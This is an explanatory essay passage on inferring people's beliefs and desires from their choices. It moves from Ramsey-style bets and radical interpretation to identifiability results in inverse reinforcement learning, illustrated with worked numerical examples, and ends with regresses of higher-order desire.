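Tsakas tries to keep to ordinary bets. He imagines a man who is paralysed by an illness and may recover within the year. Suppose his wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he is still paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 percent chance of recovery. But a dollar may be worth nine times as much to her if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. In that case, she must think the chance is only 50 percent.

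Now suppose that he enters a drug trial, and she knows that he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. We ask her to bet on which he got, first with money she will receive only if he recovers, and then with money she will receive only if he doesn't. Within each of these bets his health is the same whether she wins or loses, so the value of a dollar is also the same. Suppose her bets show that she thinks the chance that he got the placebo is 40 percent if he recovers and two thirds if he doesn't (the numbers are invented). If $r$ is the chance she gives to his recovery, these have to average out to the 50 percent she was told:

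$$0.4\,r + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-r) = 0.5$$

This gives $r = 0.625$. The chance that he recovers if he got the placebo is then 0.4 × 0.625 / 0.5 = 0.5. Assuming he doesn't know about the trial, the placebo makes no difference to him, so she would have believed the same without it. We can now conclude from the insurance policy that money is worth nine times as much to her if he recovers.

The method needs a drug that she thinks makes a difference, since otherwise her two answers would both be 50 percent and the equation would hold for every $r$. It also needs her to combine probabilities correctly. Most importantly, it assumes that once his health is settled, she doesn't care which treatment he got. Her choices can't fully prove this, but it is much easier to believe than that she values money equally whether or not he recovers. (Jay Lu proves a related result in *Bayesian Identification*. It identifies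 both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often someone makes each choice when she has more or less information.)

### Interpreting a whole person

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that the circle includes language too. If we hear a stranger say a sentence whenever it rains, we can work out either what she means or what she believes if we already know the other. In essays from the 1970s, he argued that an interpreter has to begin with a *principle of charity*, assuming that most of the stranger's beliefs are true and consistent. Without this assumption, the interpreter could explain any sentence by pairing an odd meaning with an odd belief. Davidson later proposed using a person's preferences about which sentences are true to work out her meanings, beliefs and desires together, much as Ramsey had done for beliefs and desires.

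In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to find out what he believes, wants and means. Two of Lewis's constraints on the answer bear directly on Rosa. Under his version of charity, we should ascribe to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had if we had lived his life. Under his *rationalisation principle*, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

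If the forecast Rosa saw gave a 25 percent chance of rain, and we would want money more on wet days if we had an ice cream stall, then charity supports the bottom row of her table. But if Rosa is a pessimist who always puts the chance of rain at a half, and has enough savings not to worry about a wet day, charity would lead us to get both her beliefs and her desires wrong. Davidson assumes that other people mostly agree with us about the world, and Lewis assumes that they would mostly agree with us if they had our history. These assumptions are reasonable for most people, but least reliable for the unusual people whose motives are hardest to guess.

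Lewis didn't prove that his constraints leave only one account of Karl. He held that if two quite different accounts satisfied all of them perfectly, we must not yet have found all the constraints. He made clear that he took this on faith, and someone who doubts that there is always a fact about what Karl wants has no reason to share that faith.

### Mistakes

People don't always do what would get them what they want. Many economists are reluctant to allow for this, because if any choice could be a mistake, choices might no longer reveal preferences. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, reply that even if nobody makes mistakes, we need assumptions we can't test by observing choices to infer preferences.

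Their example is a woman who always avoids a painful death when she has a choice. This seems to show that she doesn't want one. But suppose that what she gets out of an outcome depends on the menu it came from, and write $u(x\mid M)$ for the value to her of getting $x$ from menu $M$. Her preferences might be

$$u(\text{cake}\mid\{\text{cake, death}\}) > u(\text{death}\mid\{\text{cake, death}\})$$

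$$u(\text{death}\mid\{\text{death}\}) > u(\text{cake}\mid\{\text{cake}\})$$

An agent might choose cake over a painful death whenever she has the choice, but be happiest if somebody imposed the death on her. Her choices cannot show how she feels about having no choice. Even if we ask her to choose between a future in which she can only have cake and one in which she can only have death, both outcomes are available to her, so she picks the cake again.

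Köszegi and Rabin don't think anyone has these preferences. They conclude that since we already rely on untestable assumptions to rule them out, we may use other reasonable assumptions to identify people's mistakes. They propose using bets to measure what someone believes and comparing that belief with the objective probability.

Suppose Fiona is about to see a fair coin tossed. She names a number $q$ between 0 and 1, and then a computer picks a number $r$ at random. If $r$ is less than $q$, she gets a $1-r$ chance of winning a dollar if the coin lands tails. Otherwise, she gets an $r$ chance of winning a dollar if it lands heads. If she thinks the probability of tails is $b$, she thinks her chance of winning is $b(1-r)$ with the bet on tails and $(1-b)r$ with the bet on heads. The bet on tails is better exactly when $r$ is less than $b$, so she does best by naming $b$.

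Before any tosses, Fiona names 0.5. After six heads in a row she names 0.55, and after six tails 0.45. We could say that she enjoys betting that a run will end, or that she commits the *gambler's fallacy* and thinks tails is due after a run of heads. Köszegi and Rabin prefer the second explanation, partly because it helps explain her other choices. Suppose that after six heads she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the reverse, and that after six tails her preference switches. If she thinks a run is due to end, she is trying to get blueberries, so she likes them more. If she just has odd feelings about runs of coin tosses, we can't conclude anything about which berries she likes.

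They apply the same idea to small investors who lose money by trading too often. These investors may enjoy trading, or they may wrongly think they can pick the best shares. If they also bet that the shares they just bought will outperform others, that would be evidence of a mistake.

The method depends on a dollar being worth the same to Fiona after heads as after tails, which is hard to doubt. This is Savage's assumption applied to a coin, and Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge that it fails when someone already has a stake in the event. An investor needs money more if her shares fall, so she has a reason to bet against them even if she expects them to rise. If she bets on them anyway, she is probably at least as optimistic as she seems, but if she bets against them, we can't tell whether she is pessimistic or just protecting herself against a loss.

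We may also know that someone has made a mistake without knowing which of their choices was mistaken. Suppose a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would commit herself to that if she could, but then asks for it during labour. Her prediction was wrong, perhaps because she hadn't appreciated how much labour would hurt, in which case her later choice shows what is best for her. Or perhaps she still wants a birth without anaesthetic but can't hold out against the immediate pain, in which case her earlier choice shows what is best for her. Köszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that the two explanations predict differently, as with the polite guest and the dieter.

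### One policy, three agents

Köszegi and Rabin assume that people mostly try to get what they want, even if they sometimes fail. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without any such assumption.

They describe an agent by a *reward function* $R$, which says how good each action is for her in each situation, and a *planner* $P$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes her false beliefs, biases and lapses of reasoning as well as her skill. The result is a *policy* $\pi$, a rule that says what she does in every situation:

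$$P(R) = \pi$$

An observer who knows the whole policy still has to work out $P$ and $R$. Suppose Iris takes her umbrella whenever it rains and leaves it at home whenever it is dry. At least three kinds of agent would do this.

| Iris is | Reward for what she does | Reward for the alternative | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the higher reward |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lower reward |
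| A creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the rewards |

A friend who wanted to help Iris on a wet day would lend her an umbrella if Iris were rational, but hide her umbrella if Iris were anti-rational. If Iris had no goals, it wouldn't matter to her what the friend did.

The general theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. To prove it, we define a planner that produces the policy no matter what reward function we give it. Watching Iris in more places wouldn't help, since we have already assumed that we know what she would do in all of them. (It does help if we can assume that she is rational.) We also can't appeal to evolution to rule out the anti-rational Iris, because natural selection favours creatures that behave in useful ways, and she behaves exactly like the rational one.

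### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest of these explanations, by their measure, isn't the one we want. Scientists often use simplicity to choose between explanations, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, so it is a natural way to try to exclude the silly ones here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

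We get the anti-rational Iris from the rational one by reversing the sign of every reward and having her pick the lowest instead of the highest. We can do the same to any agent, including a realistic one with ordinary human biases. If $-P$ is the planner that treats each reward function as $P$ would treat its opposite, then $(-P)(-R) = P(R)$, and the program for $(-P,-R)$ needs only a few more instructions than the one for $(P,R)$. So we can hardly use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its exact opposite.

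The creature of habit is also simple. Given a program for any planner and reward function that fit Iris's behaviour, we can run it to get her policy, and then add a short instruction that says "follow this policy and want nothing". If $P_\pi$ is the planner that always follows $\pi$, then for every pair $(P,R)$ that fits,

$$K(P_\pi, 0) \le K(P,R) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra instructions. The same goes for a rational Iris who wants only to do whatever her policy says. These empty explanations are therefore always among the simplest, to within a small constant. The size of the constant depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the explanation we want takes one symbol. But to do that, they would already have to know which explanation we want.

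Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the intended explanation is much more complicated than the empty ones, because it has to include exactly how biased people are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the explanation has to include how much more. It also has to distinguish biases from people's other habits, and people disagree about which habits are biases. In one experiment, participants changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument.

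This part of the case is weaker and is presented only as a conjecture. Human behaviour is very complicated, and the shortest program that generates all of it may well be one that describes what people want and how they go wrong, just as the shortest way to list the positions of the planets for a thousand years is to write down the laws of motion and where the planets started. The empty explanations would then be slightly longer than the intended one, because they would have to contain it and add something. But the explanation that reverses all of someone's desires would also be only slightly longer. People who use this measure often halve the probability of an explanation for each extra binary digit in its program. If the reversal adds five digits, the reversed explanation is 1/32 as likely as the original, which is small but too large to ignore because mistaking someone's desires for their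 opposites is as bad as a mistake can be.

If the argument is right, something similar seems to apply to physics, where we can also change any theory in two ways that cancel out. The online essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* accepts the comparison, but notes that two physical theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction, so it doesn't matter which one we use. Which explanation of Iris we use, however, matters a great deal to her friend.

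### How people manage it anyway

People constantly guess each other's motives, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share some assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and say that we can't learn them from observation alone. Lewis's principles are examples. The anti-rational Iris violates the rationalisation principle, because wanting to get wet gives her no reason to take an umbrella.

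Assumptions about a person's mistakes have to match the kind of mistakes the person makes. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often assume that people make random errors, choosing better options more often than worse ones. But if Iris forgets her umbrella every Monday because she is in a hurry, an observer who assumes her errors are random will conclude that she likes getting wet on Mondays.

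In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong suggests that our shared assumptions come from an evolved capacity to model other people's minds. His evidence is that the same capacity leads us to see motives in the weather and the stock market. He thinks pure logic wouldn't go so badly wrong when applied to things that aren't human. He expects that aliens with a different capacity would misread us, however much they knew about us.

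A commenter on the essay objected that aliens could learn what "motivation" means from examples, as we learn what a doorknob is. Given ten clear cases of someone wanting to go for a walk, along with plenty of other information about people, they could find what the cases had in common. Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas motives are interpretations we put on agents. This reply assumes a view of motives that many people would reject, and the commenter may well be right that aliens could learn to apply the word much as we do. But the theorem would still hold, because someone has to label the examples. If we labelled every case of wanting a walk as a case of dreading one and being bad at avoiding it, the aliens could learn that instead.

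## Inferring goals from one agent observed in several environments

We couldn't find out what Iris wanted by watching her in more places, because we had assumed nothing about how she turns her goals into actions. If we do assume something about how people turn goals into actions, we can learn a lot about someone's goals by watching them in more than one environment.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of finding an agent's reward function from her policy and the rules of her environment. Economists study nearly the same problem and call it dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures. Economists usually want the reward function so that they can predict what people will do when their environment changes. For instance, Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there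 is little evidence of what Danes do when the tax is low. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues used the behavior of Danish car owners under the high tax to estimate their preferences, and then calculated what they would do under lower taxes.

### Hugo's evenings

Every evening Hugo is either rested or tired, and he either stays in or goes out. He has a 0.75 chance of being rested the next evening if he stays in and a 0.25 chance if he goes out, regardless of how he feels tonight.

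| Term | Symbol | For Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s$ | Rested or tired |
| Action | $a$ | Staying in or going out |
| Transition probabilities | $T(s'\mid s,a)$ | The chances of being rested or tired tomorrow, given tonight's state and action |
| Reward | $f(s,a)$ | How good the evening is in itself, leaving aside its effect on tomorrow |
| Discount factor | $\gamma$ | How much tomorrow's reward counts compared with tonight's, here 0.8 |

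Hugo tries to maximize the expected discounted sum of his rewards, $f(s_0,a_0)+\gamma f(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2 f(s_2,a_2)+\dots$. We watch him for years and find that he stays in on 50 percent of evenings when he is rested and 80 percent of evenings when he is tired. (All the numbers about Hugo are invented.) He may stay in because he likes quiet evenings, or because he wants to be rested tomorrow.

### Why one environment is not enough

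If we assumed that Hugo always does what is best for him, we could infer hardly anything, because a reward of zero for everything would make every action equally good and so fit whatever he did. Researchers therefore often assume that an agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. One way to model this is *entropy regularisation*, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping his choices varied. The size of the bonus depends on a number $\lambda$. Let $v(s)$ be the total that Hugo can expect from state $s$ onwards, including the bonus. His probability of choosing $a$ is then proportional to

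$$\exp\left(\frac{f(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')}{\lambda}\right)$$

This is the same logit model, extended to include the future consequences of each action. Rawat and Rust point out that economists get the same probabilities by assuming that Hugo always picks the best action but knows things we don't, such as whether a friend has just called. This approach doesn't require assuming that anyone wants variety.

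Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy $\pi$. We can choose any number we like as the value $v(s)$ of each state, and the reward

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s)$$

will produce that policy. There are no other rewards that fit. We can see roughly why by counting. Hugo's reward function consists of four numbers, one for each state and action, but we observe only two, his chances of staying in when rested and when tired. The two missing numbers are the values of the two states.

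Let $\lambda$ be 1 and the value of being tired be 0. If we choose 4 as the value of being rested, the reward for going out when rested is $\log 0.5 - 0.8\times 0.25\times 4 + 4$, or 2.51. Here are all four rewards for two choices of the value of being rested.

| | Being rested is worth 0 | Being rested is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, stays in | −0.69 | 0.91 |
| Rested, goes out | −0.69 | 2.51 |
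| Tired, stays in | −0.22 | −2.62 |
| Tired, goes out | −1.61 | −2.41 |

The first column describes a homebody. He is no better off rested than tired, and when he is tired he prefers an evening at home. The second describes a planner, who would enjoy going out more than staying in even when tired, but stays in for the sake of the next day. The two behave identically, so we couldn't tell which of them Hugo is, however long we watched him.

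Later work has confirmed this limit in more general settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite lists of states and actions. One response is to pick a single reward by convention, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls a normalisation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two such conventions, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. We could decide that going out is worth 0 to Hugo whether he is rested or tired. Staying in would then have to be worth 0.37 when he is rested and 1.75 when he is tired. This answer is definite only because we assumed something about Hugo, and he may really be the planner. Cao and colleagues note that many methods tacitly assume the agent doesn't look ahead, which would make Hugo the homebody.

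### Adding a second environment

Now the couple next door have a baby, who wakes Hugo on so many nights that he has an even chance of being rested the next day whatever he does. Staying in no longer helps him sleep. The homebody will carry on as before, but the planner has lost his reason to stay in. The table gives each one's chance of staying in. (The last column is for later.)

| | Usual nights | With the baby | With a new mattress |
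|---|---|---|---|
| Homebody, rested | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Homebody, tired | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Planner, rested | 50% | 17% | 50% |
| Planner, tired | 80% | 45% | 80% |

Suppose that Hugo does start going out more, and that his new chances of staying in are 17 and 45 percent. We can now calculate how much better it is for him to be rested than tired on usual nights. If we write down the formula for $f(s,a)$ in each environment and set the two equal, we get one equation for each state and action. Subtracting the equation for going out from the one for staying in gives

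$$\log\frac{0.50}{0.50}-\log\frac{0.17}{0.83}=0.8\times(0.75-0.25)\times\big(v(\text{rested})-v(\text{tired})\big)$$

when he is rested. The left side is about 1.6, so the difference in value is about 4, and Hugo is the planner. The equation for when he is tired also gives 4. If it had given a different number, no single reward function could have explained his behaviour in both environments.

Cao and colleagues prove this in general. If two environments differ enough, we can recover the reward up to an added constant, unless no reward function fits the agent's policies in both. The constant doesn't affect predictions, since adding 5 to every reward wouldn't change any of Hugo's choices.

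The environments have to differ in the right way, though. Suppose he gets a new mattress instead of a baby, and it raises his chance of being rested by 0.1 whatever he does, to 0.85 if he stays in and 0.35 if he goes out. All the transition probabilities have changed, but staying in still improves his chance of being rested by 0.5. The homebody and the planner would therefore both act as before, so watching him in this environment doesn't help us tell which one he is.

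Some pairs of environments are enough in theory but not in practice. If the only change is that the planner's chance of being rested after going out rises from 0.25 to 0.26, he will stay in on 49.3 percent of rested evenings instead of 50 percent. The equations have a unique solution, but we would need to watch him for tens of thousands of evenings, roughly a lifetime, to tell 49.3 percent from 50. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in measuring a policy can make the answer badly wrong when the equations are nearly redundant.

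A second discount factor can take the place of a second environment. Suppose Hugo has a friend with exactly the same rewards and the same usual nights, but who doesn't care about tomorrow at all. If Hugo is the planner, she will stay in on 17 percent of her rested evenings and 45 percent of her tired ones, because she does whatever she enjoys more. This compares different agents in the same environment, and it works only because they share a reward function. The longer version of *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* tests the idea on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Rewards inferred from only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95 reproduced that policy almost perfectly but were wrong. Adding the policy for a discount factor of 0.25 made it possible to recover the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

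### How different is different enough

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "different enough" into a condition that we can check before watching anybody. With $n$ states and two environments, the unknowns are $2n$ values, one for each state in each environment. We can never determine the constant, so we need $2n-1$ independent equations. The number of independent equations is the *rank* of a matrix, and the condition is

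$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

where $T^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $k$ is the number of actions. Hugo has two states, so we need a rank of 3. For his usual nights and the nights with the baby, the matrix is

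$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&-0.2&0.6&-0.4\\-0.6&0.8&-0.4&0.6\\0.8&-0.6&0.6&-0.4\\-0.2&0.4&-0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row minus the third equals the second minus the fourth, so one row is redundant and the rank is 3. For the usual nights and the new mattress, the rank is only 2.

Rolland and colleagues checked the condition in several simulated worlds. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as the condition requires. The condition also held for an agent on a grid of 100 squares, whether they observed it at two levels of random disturbance or at one level with two discount factors.

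It failed when part of the state was beyond the agent's control. In one of their worlds, a wind blows the agent around the grid, and nothing the agent does affects the wind. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such cases no number of environments is enough. We can see why by adding weather to Hugo's story. Perhaps sunshine makes every evening better for him by 10, whether he stays in or goes out. He can't change the weather, so his liking for sunshine never affects his choices, and we can't infer it from them. Similarly, the choices of Köszegi and Rabin's woman couldn't show how she felt about having no choice.

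We may not need to know an agent's motive to predict what it will do. After watching four agents under different winds, Rolland and colleagues gained nothing from watching more, and the reward they had recovered, though wrong, led to the right behaviour under winds they hadn't tried. We can likewise predict what Hugo will do with a new mattress from his usual nights alone, without knowing whether he is a homebody or a planner. We can predict behaviour in a new environment if every reward we haven't ruled out leads to the same choices there, but that isn't enough to identify the motive.

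Another option is to limit the possible rewards in advance. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons beyond its control. Two environments gave a rank of 552, but they needed 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's sales, its existing capital and its investment, they could recover all three weights exactly. This result depended heavily on that assumption. If the firm's managers had also cared about something else, such as their reputation, the weights would have misdescribed their goals.

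The choice of environments also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a pair of small grids in which a reward learned in the first also works in the second, but one learned in the second can fail in the first. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose the environments. The observer first watches the agent in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks whichever environment would add most to what it knows. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments.

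### What we have to assume

We concluded that Hugo was the planner because he went out more after the baby arrived, but that follows only if his rewards stayed the same. Suppose he is the homebody, and the baby also cries in the evenings, which makes staying in worse by 1.6. He will then stay in on 17 percent of rested evenings and 45 percent of tired ones, exactly as the planner would. We would conclude that he loves going out and cares a lot about being rested, when in fact he loves quiet evenings at home. We couldn't detect the mistake from the equations, because a single reward function fits both policies perfectly. It would help to watch him beside a railway line with trains only at night, since the homebody would stay in there as often as he did before the baby arrived.

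The same mistake is possible with anyone whose motives change with the context. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the reward change over time, but it has to limit the changes in some other way, for instance by assuming that they are rare. That assumption might suit a person who changes jobs every few years better than one who changes her mind whenever she sees tempting food.

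We also assumed that we knew the transition probabilities, but we need the ones Hugo believes. Suppose he thinks staying in improves his chance of being rested by only 0.25 on usual nights, when it really improves it by 0.5. Being rested would then have to be worth 8 to him to explain the same change in his behaviour, so our estimate of 4 would be half the true value. We had the same problem with Rosa's bets on the rain, where a weaker belief and a stronger desire produced the same choice.

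*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, gives a similar warning. If the researcher leaves out something that matters to the traveller's situation, the estimated reward can reflect the traveller's beliefs and constraints. A driver who avoids a bridge because she thinks it is closed will seem to dislike bridges. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) drops the assumption that we know how the agent sees the world, and finds that behaviour only partly determines the agent's view of the world too. Sometimes we can take the reward as given and infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust discuss tennis players, who presumably want to win, so we can use their serves to infer what they believe.

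Finally, we assumed that we knew how Hugo's choices depend on his rewards. If his discount factor were 0.4 instead of 0.8, we would again underestimate the value of being rested by half. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that most methods assume a constant discount factor, although there is a lot of evidence that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Most methods also assume that people are neutral about risk, which they often aren't.

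It is unclear how much damage small errors of this kind do. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, for many models, a wrong discount factor can lead to a reward whose optimal policies differ from those of the true reward, but suggests that the policies will presumably be similar if the discount factor is nearly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the errors and found that very mild mistakes about how an agent chooses can produce very large errors in the reward. The errors need not be this large, and in Hugo's case the error is moderate. But Skalse and Abate also report experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour did lead to large errors, which shrank as the models improved.

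Villin and colleagues' main results assume that the agent's choices are optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. In an appendix, they show that if the agent falls short of this, the inferred reward still carries over to other environments, with an extra error proportional to the shortfall. This is useful for predicting or imitating somebody who is nearly rational. It doesn't help us distinguish Hugo from Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent, who wants the opposite of everything Hugo wants and is as bad at pursuing his goals as Hugo is good at pursuing his own. The two would behave the same way next to the baby, the railway line and anything else.

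### Whether there is an agent at all

Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward function for any policy that assigns every action a nonzero probability, even if the policy describes a roulette wheel. So we might check whether something has goals before asking what they are. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test in *Discovering Agents*, which defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences.

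Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can set off to the left or the right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. There is cheese in the right square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left one. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. An experimenter can change the position of the cheese or the slipperiness of the ice:

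| | Chance of cheese if it sets off right | Chance if it sets off left |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cheese on the left with probability 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ice makes it slip with probability 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the mouse goes right in the first case and learns to go left in the other two, it passes the test. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't pass, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

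The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, in secret, the mouse will go right as usual, but this is no evidence against its being an agent. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine running the new set-up many times and observing the mouse once it has stopped learning. For the same reason, a mouse that fails the test may just be a slow learner.

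If the mouse passes the test, we learn that its behaviour depends on where the cheese is likely to be, which rules out a mouse that always turns right from habit. But we still don't know what the mouse wants, because a mouse that hated cheese would also switch sides if it were anti-rational, like one of the three versions of Iris.

The result also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails the test. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, if Hugo goes out every Friday out of habit, and would continue to do so however badly he slept afterwards, he fails the test on Fridays.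 But he may have formed the habit when he had Saturdays off, and might never have formed it if he had worked on Saturdays. In that case, the system made up of Hugo and the years in which he formed the habit passes the test.

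## Infinite regresses in inferring motives from choices

If Hugo goes out on Fridays out of habit, we can explain his Fridays by the years in which he formed the habit. Someone could then ask why he formed that habit and not another one, and whatever we answered, they could ask about that too. An *infinite regress* is a series like this, in which each answer raises the same question again, without end. Several ways of inferring motives from choices lead to one. (Kolm's argument also repeated a step, adding one cause after another to the options, but he expected to run out of causes.)

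An infinite regress isn't always a problem. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that an act can't owe its intelligence to earlier planning, because that planning would also have to be intelligent, and so would need still earlier planning. He thought this regress was enough to refute the theory. Mongin disagrees in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000). Game theorists often assume that two players know the rules, that each knows the other knows them, that each knows this too, and so on forever. The players don't have to work through these steps one by one. If someone reads the rules aloud to both of them together, they gain all of this knowledge at once.

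Mongin suggests treating a regress as a sequence. The regress is harmless if every step from some point onwards gives the same answer, and vicious if the answers never settle. Even a harmless regress can be a problem for inferring motives from choices, because the agent's choices may not show where it settles.

### Desires behind desires

The woman who gives 600 dollars to the hospital says she feels for the patients. A cynic replies that she says so because she wants people to admire her. If she says she doesn't care about admiration, he replies that she wants to think of herself as modest.

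In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper argues that whatever someone believes about herself, a cynic can suggest that she believes it only because of some desire, then that she, or the cynic, believes in that desire only because the belief serves a further desire, and so on. Piper attributes this regress to the view that everything a person says or does is a means to satisfying some desire. In her example, Dick proposes a moral project. If we took him at his word, we could discuss whether the project was good and whether to join in. Once we treat his words as a means to something else he wants, we suspect him of manipulating us, and nothing he says can remove the suspicion. Dick can't remove it for himself either, since he may have a motive for believing whatever he discovers about himself.

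Economists can reach a similar position without being cynical. In his 1977 article *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen pointed out that we can define people's interests so that everyone is selfish. If someone's choices are consistent, we can find a utility function that they maximise. If we call this function the person's own interest, then every consistent person, miser or saint, pursues their own interest whatever they choose. So when a donor gives, we learn that she ranked giving above not giving, but not that she gave for the sake of her own interest, because the definition would have fitted her equally well if she had kept the money.

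The cynic does a little better than this, because he names a desire each time, and we can work out what someone with that desire would do. Suppose he says that the donor gives only to feel good about herself, and suppose we could offer her a choice. She can give the hospital her 600 dollars and forget having given it, or she can keep the money and falsely remember giving it. If the cynic is right, she should choose the false memory. If she chooses to give and forget, he has to say that she wanted to feel good for the few seconds before she forgot. He can always find another desire, but each one has to fit everything else we know about her, and they get harder to believe.

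So this regress doesn't defeat the ordinary explanation. A further desire is always possible, but that doesn't mean there is one. The regress would defeat the explanation only if we had to rule out every possible further desire before accepting any explanation, or if every desire needed another desire behind it, since then no desire would explain anything.

Piper answers that we normally accept the explanation that best coheres with our other beliefs about the person, and reconsider it only when we learn something that doesn't fit. If the donor also visits patients who have no other visitors, and never mentions it, sympathy fits well. If we hear that she asked about the board in the lobby before she signed the cheque, we may reconsider. The explanation doesn't have to be a desire. Piper notes that absentmindedness, insensitivity or naivety is often enough, as when someone forgets to thank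 a nurse.

People do stop the regress this way, and it is hard to see what else they could do, but the answer then depends on who is asking. The donor's friend and her rival may infer different motives from the same cheque, because each looks for an explanation that fits what they already believe about her. If the rival has always read her earlier kindnesses cynically, the cynical explanation will fit his beliefs best. New evidence might bring the two to agree, but the rival might also interpret that evidence cynically.

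### Wanting to want

Some of our desires are about our own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants not to act on his desire for the drug. The other has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. If both take the drug, an observer sees the same choice.

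Richard Jeffrey, whose rule for uncertain evidence we used for Greta's dinner party, showed in *Preference among Preferences* (1974) how a theory of choice can include such cases. In his theory people rank propositions, and "Lena prefers smoking to not smoking" is itself a proposition, so Lena can rank it too. Suppose she gives these values to the four possibilities (the numbers are invented):

| | She smokes | She doesn't smoke |
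|---|---|---|
| She craves cigarettes | 4 | 1 |
| She doesn't crave them | 3 | 8 |

As long as she craves cigarettes, she prefers smoking (4) to not smoking (1). But she would rather not crave them, because then she wouldn't smoke and would get 8 instead of 4. The two preferences are consistent, and one table contains both.

In *Rational Fools*, Sen proposed that people can rank preference rankings themselves, and he called such a ranking of rankings a *meta-ranking*. For example, someone may act on a ranking that puts her own income first while thinking it would be morally better to act on one that gave more weight to other people's needs.

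We can ask the same questions about a higher preference that we asked about the lower one. Lena wants not to crave cigarettes, but perhaps she picked up this wish from her disapproving parents and would rather be someone who smoked without feeling bad about it. We could then ask whether she is happy with *that* preference. If a preference were really hers only when she had a higher one that endorsed it, no preference would be really hers, because each higher preference would need another above it, without end.

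Frankfurt accepted that the series has no limit in theory, but he thought a person can end it by identifying herself decisively with one of her desires. On his view, this commitment answers all the higher questions at once. In 1975 Gary Watson objected that higher-order desires are just more desires, so it is unclear why they should have special authority over the others. If Frankfurt says that their authority comes from the decisive commitment, then the commitment explains the authority and their higher order does not, so we need to know what the commitment is. An observer may also be unable to tell a person who has committed herself from one who has merely stopped questioning her desires.

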